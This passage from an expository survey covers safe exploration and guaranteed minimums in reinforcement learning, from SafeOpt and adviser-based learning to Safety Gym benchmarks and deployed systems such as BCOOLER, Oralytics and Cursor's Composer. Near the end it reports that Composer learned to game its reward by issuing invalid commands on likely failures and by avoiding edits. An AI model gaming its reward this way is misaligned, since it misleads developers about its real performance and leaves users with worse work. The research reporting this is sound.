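The rover could judge distant ground by sight. An agent can also judge an untried setting from the results of similar ones, if it knows how quickly performance can change between settings. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt. One application is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could be painful.

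Let $f(x)$ be the unknown performance of setting $x$, which the agent can measure with some noise. Every setting it tests must have $f(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is the threshold. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe and a number $L$, the most that performance can change per unit of distance. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower confidence bound on $f(x)$, the algorithm certifies another setting $x'$ when

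$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two settings.

Suppose the starting setting has a performance of 1.0, the slope is at most 2 and the threshold is 0.6. Performance can't fall below 0.6 within a distance of $(1.0-0.6)/2 = 0.2$, so every setting that close is safe to test. If a setting 0.2 away has a performance of 1.2, every setting within 0.3 of it is also safe. Noise makes these steps shorter. If the agent knows only that the first setting's performance is at least 0.9, it can move 0.15.

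Among the settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe region, SafeOpt always tests the one whose performance is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every test stays above the threshold and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely. SafeOpt never reaches a better setting that lies beyond a wide stretch where performance drops below 0.6. It also can't move from a starting setting whose performance is exactly 0.6, just as the algorithms for cost limits need a starting policy strictly within the limit.

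Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tested a modified SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller that moves the drone 1 metre sideways, starting from values that worked poorly. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly cause a crash. In 30 test flights, it found a controller with a smooth, fast response and never tested one below the performance threshold. A standard optimiser would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

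The modified algorithm doesn't use $L$, which Berkenkamp and colleagues considered one more number to tune. It certifies a setting if the predicted performance minus two standard deviations is above the threshold. The original theorem requires a much wider margin, of

$$\sqrt{2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

standard deviations at test $t$, where $B$ limits the complexity of $f$ and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal. With $B = \gamma_t = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 280 standard deviations at the thirtieth test. The flights are good evidence that the method can work, but the theorem doesn't explain their safety.

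The smoothness assumption works for doses, speeds and controller settings, which an agent can change a little at a time. It doesn't help with the goods lift, because the robot has no smaller version of entering it to try first. SafeOpt also assumes that one test doesn't affect the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the method to agents that move between states, by requiring that each step be certified as safe and that the agent be able to return. The extension works only in environments where every action has a predictable result.

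### Asking an adviser

People often know what is dangerous without being able to write it down. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption, because for any task a person can do, someone already has the necessary knowledge. It is hard to get that knowledge into the algorithm. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand any step to an adviser and watch what the adviser does.

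Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has some small probability of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of possible environments. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action in every environment the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. In the example with the swapped actions, the agent needs to delegate only once, because the adviser's choice shows which action is safe.

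If the agent plans over a horizon of $H$ steps, its total regret grows in proportion to $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations in proportion to $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent makes about ten times as many delegations, and its average regret per step falls to a tenth. A small chance of disaster remains because the agent drops unlikely environments from its list and may drop the real one.

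A real robot almost never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it also has to decide when an old answer still applies. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an adviser's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that even under this assumption, and with an adviser who never causes a catastrophe, an agent can be almost certain to cause one if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

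The proof relies on many tiny risks adding up. Suppose that situations fall into 10,000 groups, that one of two actions is right in each group, and that learning the answer for one group doesn't help with the others. A wrong action causes a disaster once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 groups. It will be wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding disaster.

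The agent can do much better if the adviser follows a rule simple enough to learn, such as "slow down when anyone is closer than a certain distance". The agent predicts the adviser's action and checks whether the adviser has taken that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps $T$ grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the adviser and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

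The 2025 paper extends this result to reward in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

while the bound on extra harm shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and 530,000 when $n = 10$. The corresponding bounds on extra harm are 0.03 and 0.53. A robot with a camera needs far more than ten numbers, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

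Cohen and colleagues propose a similar remedy for their own theorem. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. They accept that a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions would be a better solution if the supervisor could be trusted to recognise them, but they doubt that this holds in many complex environments. A person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins it. Clouse and Utgoff's teacher from 1992, who intervened when it seemed necessary, could have made this mistake.

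None of these agents is guaranteed to be safer than its adviser. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a task safely enough to advise an agent, it may be better not to use AI for it.

### What each approach assumes

The table lists the main assumption behind each approach and one way in which it could fail.

| Approach | What people must know or supply | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
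| Training in a simulator | A limit on the gap between simulator and reality | Every version leaves out wet floors |
| Learning from records | Records that cover the new policy's actions, from a system that stays the same | Builders close the corridor |
| Restricting the actions | A Lyapunov function, or a model of everything the environment can do | Water enters the tank faster than the model allows |
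| Staying close to a baseline | An acceptable policy, and resets or a way to recover from any action | The robot breaks a wheel |
| Limiting only harm | A safe starting or fallback policy, and a cost that measures the harm | Nobody counts blocked fire doors |
| Keeping a way back | Reliable beliefs about places not yet visited | The map misses a steep slope |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting setting and a limit on how quickly performance changes | Performance drops sharply between two tests |
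| Asking for help | A safe adviser and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations | A new danger looks familiar |

Some of these assumptions are easier to meet than others. A hospital that runs a robot already has a baseline policy, but finding a trustworthy limit on the slope of an unknown function may take years of experience. Some methods also require capabilities that physical systems rarely have. Wendl and colleagues criticise one earlier algorithm, MASE, for relying on an emergency stop that can freeze the system in any state. A drone in mid-air has no such stop, though a robot in a corridor may have something similar.

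### When the assumption is wrong

The example of the two buildings also shows why these assumptions are hard to check. Each assumption rules out building B, but a robot that keeps to the corridor collects the same data in both buildings, so safe data alone can never confirm the assumption.

Data can sometimes refute such an assumption, however. Suppose SafeOpt assumes a slope of at most 2, but two settings 0.1 apart differ in value by 0.5. Ignoring noise, the slope must reach at least 5 somewhere between them, so an engineer can stop the experiment. But this evidence may come too late. If the starting setting is worth 1 and the value falls with a slope of 5 to the first new setting, 0.2 away, that setting is worth 0 instead of the guaranteed minimum of 0.6.

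There is no standard way to find a safe value for the slope. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) derives it from a limit on the function's complexity, but someone has to assume that limit too. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate an unknown slope or safety threshold as an open question. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use a slope limit. They still depend on similar assumptions, because their statistical model has to specify how quickly performance varies.

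An error in a shield's model can be discovered before it causes harm. If the designers of the water tank assumed an inflow of at most 2 litres a second and a sensor reads 2.5 while the tank is half empty, they have time to correct the model. If the tank is nearly full at that reading, it may overflow before they can.

The baseline policy is the easiest to check, since the hospital only has to keep running it, but ruling out rare failures still takes a long time. After 300 trips without an accident, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free trips, or about four years at 20 trips a day. Even then, the hospital would not know how the baseline performs in places that only the learner visits.

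An agent that relies on asking for help can fail without warning if it doesn't recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs a perfect way of measuring how similar two situations are, and they compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar data, "a major open problem". In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, however, an agent that compares only sizes will treat the larger spot as familiar and won't ask the doctor who could have corrected it.

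The usual precaution is to assume something worse than the best guess. With a slope limit of 4 instead of 2, SafeOpt certifies only settings within 0.1 of the start, but it stays safe even if the true slope is twice what the engineers expected. Berkenkamp and colleagues say engineers can usually choose similarly cautious values for the drone's statistical model, though this takes more test flights.

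## How much learning a minimum costs

The extra test flights delay the drone's learning, but it can still find a good controller eventually. Other guarantees have worse effects. A guarantee can cause a one-off loss, slow learning throughout, or permanently exclude the best policy, and these effects differ greatly over a long period.

The table shows how much a guarantee might add to the hospital robot's average loss per trip, assuming its regret after $K$ trips would be $200\sqrt{K}$ points without the guarantee.

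| Effect of the guarantee | Over 1,000 trips | Over 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 2,000 points | 2 | 0.02 |
| Regret twice as large throughout | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Best permitted policy scores 6 points less | 6 | 6 |

### Why a reward floor has a one-off cost

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no learner can keep a reward floor for free. Their result concerns a floor on the running total. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the worst-case regret over $K$ episodes is at least proportional to

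$$\xi\sqrt{K} + \xi^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)}, \qquad \xi^2 = H^3|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|.$$

Here $\xi$ measures how hard the task is to learn, and it grows with the number of steps $H$, states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$. The gap $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best policy and the baseline, and $\kappa$ is the permitted shortfall below the baseline per episode. The first term is the regret a learner incurs even without a floor. The second is the extra regret due to the floor, and it doesn't grow with $K$.

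The cost arises because exploration loses most at the start. In the worst case, $n$ exploratory episodes lose at least about $\xi\sqrt{n}$ compared with the best policy. The floor lies $\kappa+\Delta$ below the best policy, so it allows a loss of $(\kappa+\Delta)n$. The learner's shortfall is therefore

$$\xi\sqrt{n} - (\kappa+\Delta)n.$$

This shortfall rises to a peak of $\xi^2/4(\kappa+\Delta)$, then falls once the learner has improved enough to exceed the minimum. The learner has to offset the peak by running the baseline, which exceeds the minimum by $\kappa$ per episode. That takes $\xi^2/4\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)$ episodes, and each loses $\Delta$ compared with the best policy. Multiplying the number of episodes by $\Delta$ gives the second term, apart from the factor of 4.

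For a bandit with about nine actions, $\xi$ is roughly 3. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the shortfall peaks at 7.5 after 25 exploratory rounds. The learner needs 75 baseline rounds to cover it, which add 15 to its regret. If $\kappa$ is 0.05, it needs 180 baseline rounds, which add 36. Halving the permitted shortfall raises the factor $\Delta/\kappa(\kappa+\Delta)$ from 6.7 to 16.

The floor has little effect on learning when the baseline is nearly optimal. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the factor is only 0.9. A very poor baseline can't raise the factor above $1/\kappa$, which is 10 here, because the floor is then also very low. If $\kappa$ is zero, the factor is infinite.

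The calculation also shows that BudgetFirst, the crude method that saves up before it explores, saved more than it needed to. Wu and colleagues made it save enough to cover the largest loss over the whole of learning, which grows with the number of rounds. Yang and colleagues showed that it only has to save enough to cover the peak. With that change, and if $\Delta$ is known, BudgetFirst matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

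A one-off loss can still be spread over many episodes. The small test problems used by Li and colleagues had five states, five actions and three steps, so $\xi^2 = 675$. Leaving out constants, the floor's term is the larger of the two until about episode 30,000 when $\kappa = 0.1$, and about episode 170,000 when $\kappa = 0.05$. At 20 trips a day, reaching those episodes would take about 4 years and 24 years, respectively.

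### The earlier bound for bandits

Wu and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for bandits. With $A$ actions besides the baseline and $n$ rounds, the worst-case expected regret is at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{A}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\; \frac{\sqrt{An}}{7.2}\right\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average reward and $\alpha$ the permitted percentage loss, so $\alpha\mu_0$ plays the part of $\kappa$. Take four other actions, a baseline worth 0.5 and 10,000 rounds. If the learner may lose 10%, the floor's term is 1.6 and the ordinary term is 28, so the floor adds nothing to the bound. If it may lose only 0.1%, the floor's term is 155.

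This formula doesn't contain $\Delta$ because the proof relies on environments where the baseline's gap is many times the permitted shortfall. In those environments, $\Delta/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta))$ is close to $1/\kappa$, so the two bounds agree. The bound by Yang and colleagues also covers baselines with smaller gaps.

The bound for bandits holds even if the floor applies only to the total after the last round. So in the worst case, most of the loss comes from having a floor at all rather than from checking it in every round.

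Several stricter or more general floors also have one-off costs:

- *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) proves this for rewards that depend linearly on an action's features, so the number of actions can be infinite.
- *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* does so for the reward actually received, not just its expected value.
- *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does so for a floor at every step of every episode, under extra assumptions about the environment.

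For a floor in every episode, the proven upper bound on the reward StepMix loses by keeping to the floor contains the factor $\Delta/\kappa^2$. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, this factor is 20, three times the one in the lower bound. The lower bound was proved for a looser floor on the running total, so it doesn't show whether a floor in every episode must mean losing more reward.

The loss from guaranteeing a minimum may also be larger when rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose for this case has a loss proportional to $1/\kappa^2$ instead of $1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.05$, this factor is 400 instead of 20. They don't know whether a better algorithm or a better proof could remove the difference.

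### Limits that slow learning throughout

The regret bounds of OptPess-LP and DOPE are inversely proportional to the safe policy's margin below the limit. A margin of 0.1 therefore makes the whole bound ten times as large as a margin of 1 would, however long learning lasts. Since the bound on average regret per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, guaranteeing the same average takes 100 times as many episodes.

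StepMix shows that this slowdown is avoidable for a reward floor, but part of it may be unavoidable for a limit on harm. The lower bound by Zuo and Stradi still divides $\sqrt{K}$ by the largest margin that any policy can achieve. A likely reason for the difference is that a learner with a reward floor moves away from the floor as it improves, while a learner with a limit on harm often moves towards the limit. For example, the robot that used the waiting room on one trip in five was exactly at its collision limit, so it had no room for errors in its estimates.

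### When the allowance is a fixed sum

When the allowed loss is set as a percentage, it grows as the learner keeps working. Limiting the loss to a fixed sum, however long a company experiments, is harder. Lattimore (2015) quantified this difficulty in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*.

He measures regret separately against each action. The worst-case regret against action $i$ is the most that the learner could lose, in any environment, compared with playing $i$ in every round. If this is at most $B$ for one favoured action, then for some other action it must be at least about

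$$\frac{nA}{B},$$

where $A$ is again the number of other actions. With one other action and 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats both alike can keep its regret to about 100 against each, leaving out constants. If it may lose only 10 against the favoured action, it may lose 1,000 against the other. If it may lose only 1, it may lose 10,000, which is everything it could have gained.

Small improvements take many trials to detect. Finding out whether an action is 0.1 better or 0.1 worse than the favoured one takes roughly $1/0.1^2 = 100$ trials when rewards have a standard deviation of about 1. If the action is worse, those trials lose 10 in total. A difference of 0.05 takes roughly 400 trials to detect and could lose 20. A learner allowed to lose only 10 may therefore miss an improvement of just under 0.1 per round, which adds up to nearly 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

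Lattimore called the result "elegant, but disappointing", because guaranteeing a minimum hardly slows learning when the learner can also see the rewards of actions it didn't take. An investor can compare a new strategy with the present one by following share prices, without buying anything, but the robot can't find out how long the passage takes without driving through it.

The result also explains the bound for bandits. If the floor permits a loss of $\kappa$ per round, the total permitted loss over $n$ rounds is $B = \kappa n$. Substituting this into $nA/B$ gives $A/\kappa$, the one-off regret found by Wu and colleagues. It stays constant because the permitted loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

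### Baselines that already explore

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* seems to contradict Lattimore's result. Its algorithm, DUET, keeps the expected loss against the baseline logarithmic, while its regret against the best action grows only with the square root of time, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under Lattimore's formula, that regret would grow almost in proportion to time.

The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. In Lattimore's case, taking the favoured action gives no information about the others. DUET's baseline chooses at random and must include each part of every possible action with at least some probability $\delta$. If an action is a route through the hospital and the robot times each stretch of corridor, the baseline must sometimes use each stretch, though it need never have used the whole of the best route. Running the baseline therefore provides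 data about all routes, at no loss compared with the baseline.

DUET starts by splitting the choices equally between the learner and the baseline. When estimates from the data show that the learner is well ahead of the baseline, DUET doubles the learner's share. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with a smaller share for the learner. The share rises only after an estimated gain that covers what the larger share could lose, so the expected loss between restarts never exceeds twice the largest loss possible in one round. Because the budget doubles at each restart, the number of restarts grows only logarithmically.

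With single actions, losses between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the learner's expected total loss over a million rounds exceeds the baseline's by at most 56. For ordinary bandits, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) guarantees an expected excess of at most 1 if the baseline plays every action with probability at least $\delta$. The algorithm's regret against the best action then grows as $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

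Neither result holds without coverage. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* gives a lower bound on regret when the baseline always plays the same one of two actions. If the learner's loss against this baseline is at most $B$, and $B$ is below $\sqrt{T}/30$, some environment forces regret of at least $T/330B$. Over 100 million rounds with $B = 20$, the bound is about 15,000, and with $B$ fixed it grows in proportion to $T$.

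Coverage itself lowers the baseline's score, so a comparison with the baseline hides this loss. If the corridor scores 75 and the passage scores 0, a baseline that takes the passage on one trip in ten averages only 67.5, which means the hospital was already losing 7.5 points per trip to exploration.

DUET's guarantee is also weaker than most in this field because it holds on average over possible runs, not with high probability in each one. The bound on its regret against the best action contains the cube of a logarithmic factor. In the example above, that factor is 28, so its cube is about 22,000. If the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1, the bound is uninformative until learning has lasted more than 100 billion rounds.

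### Losing the best policy for good

A reward floor can delay the learner in finding the best policy but can't rule that policy out, because the best policy scores at least as much as the baseline. The exception is a policy that the learner can find only by risking permanent damage, such as one that uses the untested goods lift.

Restricting the actions can exclude the best policy even when that policy is harmless, as the losses of 6% in 1993 and 11% on the robot arm showed. Proofs about shields omit such losses because they compare the learner with the best policy that the shield permits. The learner's regret relative to the best policy overall grows in proportion to the number of trips.

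If the best return is 100 points a trip, a permanent loss of 6% takes 334 trips to exceed a one-off loss of 2,000 points. But that comparison leaves out how quickly each robot learns. The unrestricted learner of 1993 needed 20,000 trials to catch up, which would take almost three years at 20 trips a day, and a hospital might replace the robot before then.

The size of a permanent loss depends on how well the designer chose the restriction, so the bounds can't predict it. The measurements come from a few simulated tasks and don't show how large the loss would be with a less skilful designer.

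### When a minimum speeds learning up

Restrictions can also make learning faster, and the formula for $\xi$ gives an estimate of how much. If a shield removes three quarters of the actions in every state, $\xi$ and the bound on ordinary regret both fall by half, and the regret added by a reward floor falls to a quarter of its former value. This is consistent with the experiments in which shielded agents learned sooner than unshielded ones, though a shielded agent still learns only the best policy the shield permits.

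Some of the gain comes from information about the baseline rather than from the guarantee itself. Wu and colleagues compared a version of their algorithm that was given the baseline's average reward with one that had to learn it. The first did better even when they set the permitted loss to 100%, which removes the floor, so an unrestricted learner with the same information would have had the same advantage.

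The safety requirement itself more clearly helped the simulated Mars rover, which learned least without one. Where mistakes can end learning, an agent that avoids them has more time to explore.

### What the bounds leave out

These lower bounds describe the worst environment, and most tasks are easier. Wu and colleagues show that permitting only a very small loss slows learning only slightly if the baseline is close to the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards those alternatives.

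The formulas also depend on the total number of states. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 10 billion states. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the theorem applies to this robot only after more than 300 billion episodes. Yang and colleagues give a second bound for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features. It replaces the number of states and actions with $d^2$, but the best algorithm they analyse has a regret bound whose main term is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

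Neural networks fit neither description. Yang and colleagues did not settle the case of learners that don't build a model of the environment, a group that includes many deep learning methods. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* later gave the first regret bound for such learners under a baseline guarantee. For larger problems, the evidence is mostly experimental. In tests that included continuous states, the algorithm from *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* performed about as well as leading methods and had far fewer episodes of excessive exploration.

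## Whether the guarantees hold in tests and in deployed systems

Most of the theorems don't cover neural networks, and the ones that do rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a minimum holds in practice by counting how often learners fall below it, in simulated tasks or in real use.

### Counting failures in simulation

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing learners that must limit harm. One of three robots has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes every episode. In the standard comparison, each episode has 1,000 steps, and a learner may take at most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average.

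According to *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), the benchmark reports the return and cost of the current policy. To record failures during training, it also reports a *cost rate*, the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps. The limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

The cost rate covers all of training, so early failures count even if the final policy is safe, but a learner can offset them with low costs later. Suppose a learner trains for 10,000 episodes with a limit of 25, costing 100 in each of the first 2,000 episodes and 5 in each of the rest. Its average is 24, which is within the limit, although it spent 2,000 episodes at four times the permitted cost. Achiam acknowledges that a long run can average away early harm, and that the measure doesn't distinguish steady costs from wildly varying ones.

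The table gives Achiam's averages over 18 tasks, with three runs of each. All figures are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the limit. The second and third algorithms use primal-dual training, which puts an adjustable penalty on cost.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price on cost | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
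| TRPO with a price on cost | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO, which limits the damage from each update, exceeded the cost limit in nearly every task. Achiam, one of its inventors, reports that this contradicts their 2017 results and suspects errors in CPO's estimate of cost. The primal-dual methods ended close to the limit but lost most of the return. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a penalty on cost earned no return, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk.

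In 2025, Gao and colleagues still found persistent violations during training. They compared methods on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that Ji and colleagues released in 2023, and on four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each method six times for 10 million steps, again with a cost limit of 25. Their own method, MICE, adds cost near states that caused harm before. It greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks and stayed within the limit throughout training in the running tasks. In one running task, a primal-dual method earned more reward than MICE, but only by exceeding the limit.

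These results are curves averaged over six runs, so a single run could have exceeded the limit while the average stayed below it. The theorem behind MICE is also weak. Its bound on cost is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the added costs. In the earlier example, CPO's bound allowed an excess of 140, so that expected total would have to be at least 140 for the theorem to guarantee that the limit held. The simulator also reports every cost exactly, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real measurements may be noisy.

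Tests on real machines avoid that problem but are usually short. SOOPER's race car stayed within its limit in all five training runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence bound still allows for failures in up to 45% of runs.

### Cooling two buildings

In a much longer test, DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane had a learner called BCOOLER control the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to use as little energy as possible. The fallback policy was the existing controller, a set of hand-written rules.

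BCOOLER had no guaranteed minimum performance for energy use. Building managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks, but no rule enforced this. Its 59 limits on settings and 24 limits on sensor readings concerned comfort and equipment, in line with the view that only harm needs a strict limit.

A limit on a setting is easy to enforce, because the program can delete any action that breaks it. Luo and colleagues could therefore guarantee all 59. A limit on a reading, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. BCOOLER predicted each reading with ten neural networks and kept an action only if

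$$\mu + \sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and $u$ is the limit. If the true reading followed a bell curve with that average and spread, an action that only just passed would still break the limit 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues accordingly claim no guarantee for these 24 limits.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it tried an uncertain action that looked promising. It retrained every day on the data collected so far. Engineers tested new models against a few dozen known facts about the plant, for example that running too many chillers wastes energy when demand is low. The combined score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

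Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The engineers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to switch it back on.

In each three-month test, the two controllers alternated daily, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar temperatures and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. In the one test for which they show the record of each limit on readings, BCOOLER met these limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. This is roughly the protection a baseline guarantee would have provided.

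That record needs careful interpretation because people changed the limits during the tests. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so the engineers and Trane relaxed those limits. Also, the limits applied to sensor readings, and sensors drift. In one case a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one. BCOOLER learned to correct for this, but if the main thermometer had been wrong, the readings could have stayed within the limit while the water was too warm.

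*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result but describes the evidence as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

### Prompts to brush and to cut down on cannabis

Mistakes mattered less in Oralytics, a clinical trial in Los Angeles with 79 people at risk of dental disease. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each person took part for 70 days. Twice a day, a learning program decided whether to send an encouraging message an hour before the person's usual brushing time. Every Sunday, the program updated its policy using data from all participants.

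The trial set no minimum for brushing. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe upper and lower limits on the number of messages per person, which staff checked every day. They also wanted everyone to keep receiving some messages if the software failed, so they prepared fallbacks:

- Every morning the program made a 70-day schedule for each phone, which the phone could keep using if no new one arrived.
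- If the program couldn't make a proper schedule, it chose each message by the equivalent of a coin toss.
- If data were missing or damaged, the program stored them but didn't learn from them.

A coin toss is an acceptable fallback policy here because an unnecessary message does little harm. Trella and colleagues say that in a trial where an action such as giving a drug could have side effects, the participant's current state should restrict the available actions.

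Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, list the failures by date. The program went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Their phones kept using their old schedules. On three days the program couldn't read its own database, and up to seven people got schedules chosen by coin toss. On eight days, app data for one person were missing or unusable. A separate engineering fault ruined the data of seven participants.

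The checks for too many or too few messages never found a problem in Oralytics or in MiWaves, a 30-day trial with 122 young cannabis users. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compares the two trials. The checks covered only what the learning program chose. Oralytics staff once noticed that only a few participants had any messages scheduled. The learning program had worked correctly, but the software that passed on its schedules had stopped waiting too soon and sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed the fault on the next working day, and the team recorded it at the lowest of three severity levels.

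MiWaves had a similar problem on its first day. Staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning program didn't receive this information, so it gave some people the treatment chosen for others. A theorem about the value of a policy $\pi_k$ assumes that the system runs $\pi_k$, and in both trials that assumption failed for some people.

Other errors trigger no alarm. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that Oralytics participants gave their usual brushing times before the trial and that nobody updated those times. If someone's habits changed, the program could send a permitted number of messages but at the wrong times.

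There is some evidence that the program learned within its limits. Trella and colleagues compared its estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which messages had no effect in a given situation. The program had learned that evening messages helped people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in a similar morning situation could have been chance. The researchers left the health results to a separate analysis. Every participant had the program, so the trial has no comparison group to show whether it made anyone brush less.

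### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses on-line learning to train the language model behind its programming assistant, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards and adjusts the model, in a cycle that takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated training works very well for coding, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

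Cursor tests each new version on a collection of tasks and deploys it only if it finds no significant regressions. The floor is therefore relative to the previous version, and Cursor both sets and enforces it. The tasks include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as the company's own benchmark of real software engineering.

Cursor also compared versions on live users. The measure of how often Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these results. The results are evidence of an average improvement, but some versions along the way could still have been worse than the one before.

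Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward in both cases.

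Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to hide, and that each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". This is fair, but it also means users may encounter the fault before the engineers do.

An earlier Cursor system, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

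$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. This encourages the learner to meet a minimum but doesn't force it to. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

### An update that passed its tests

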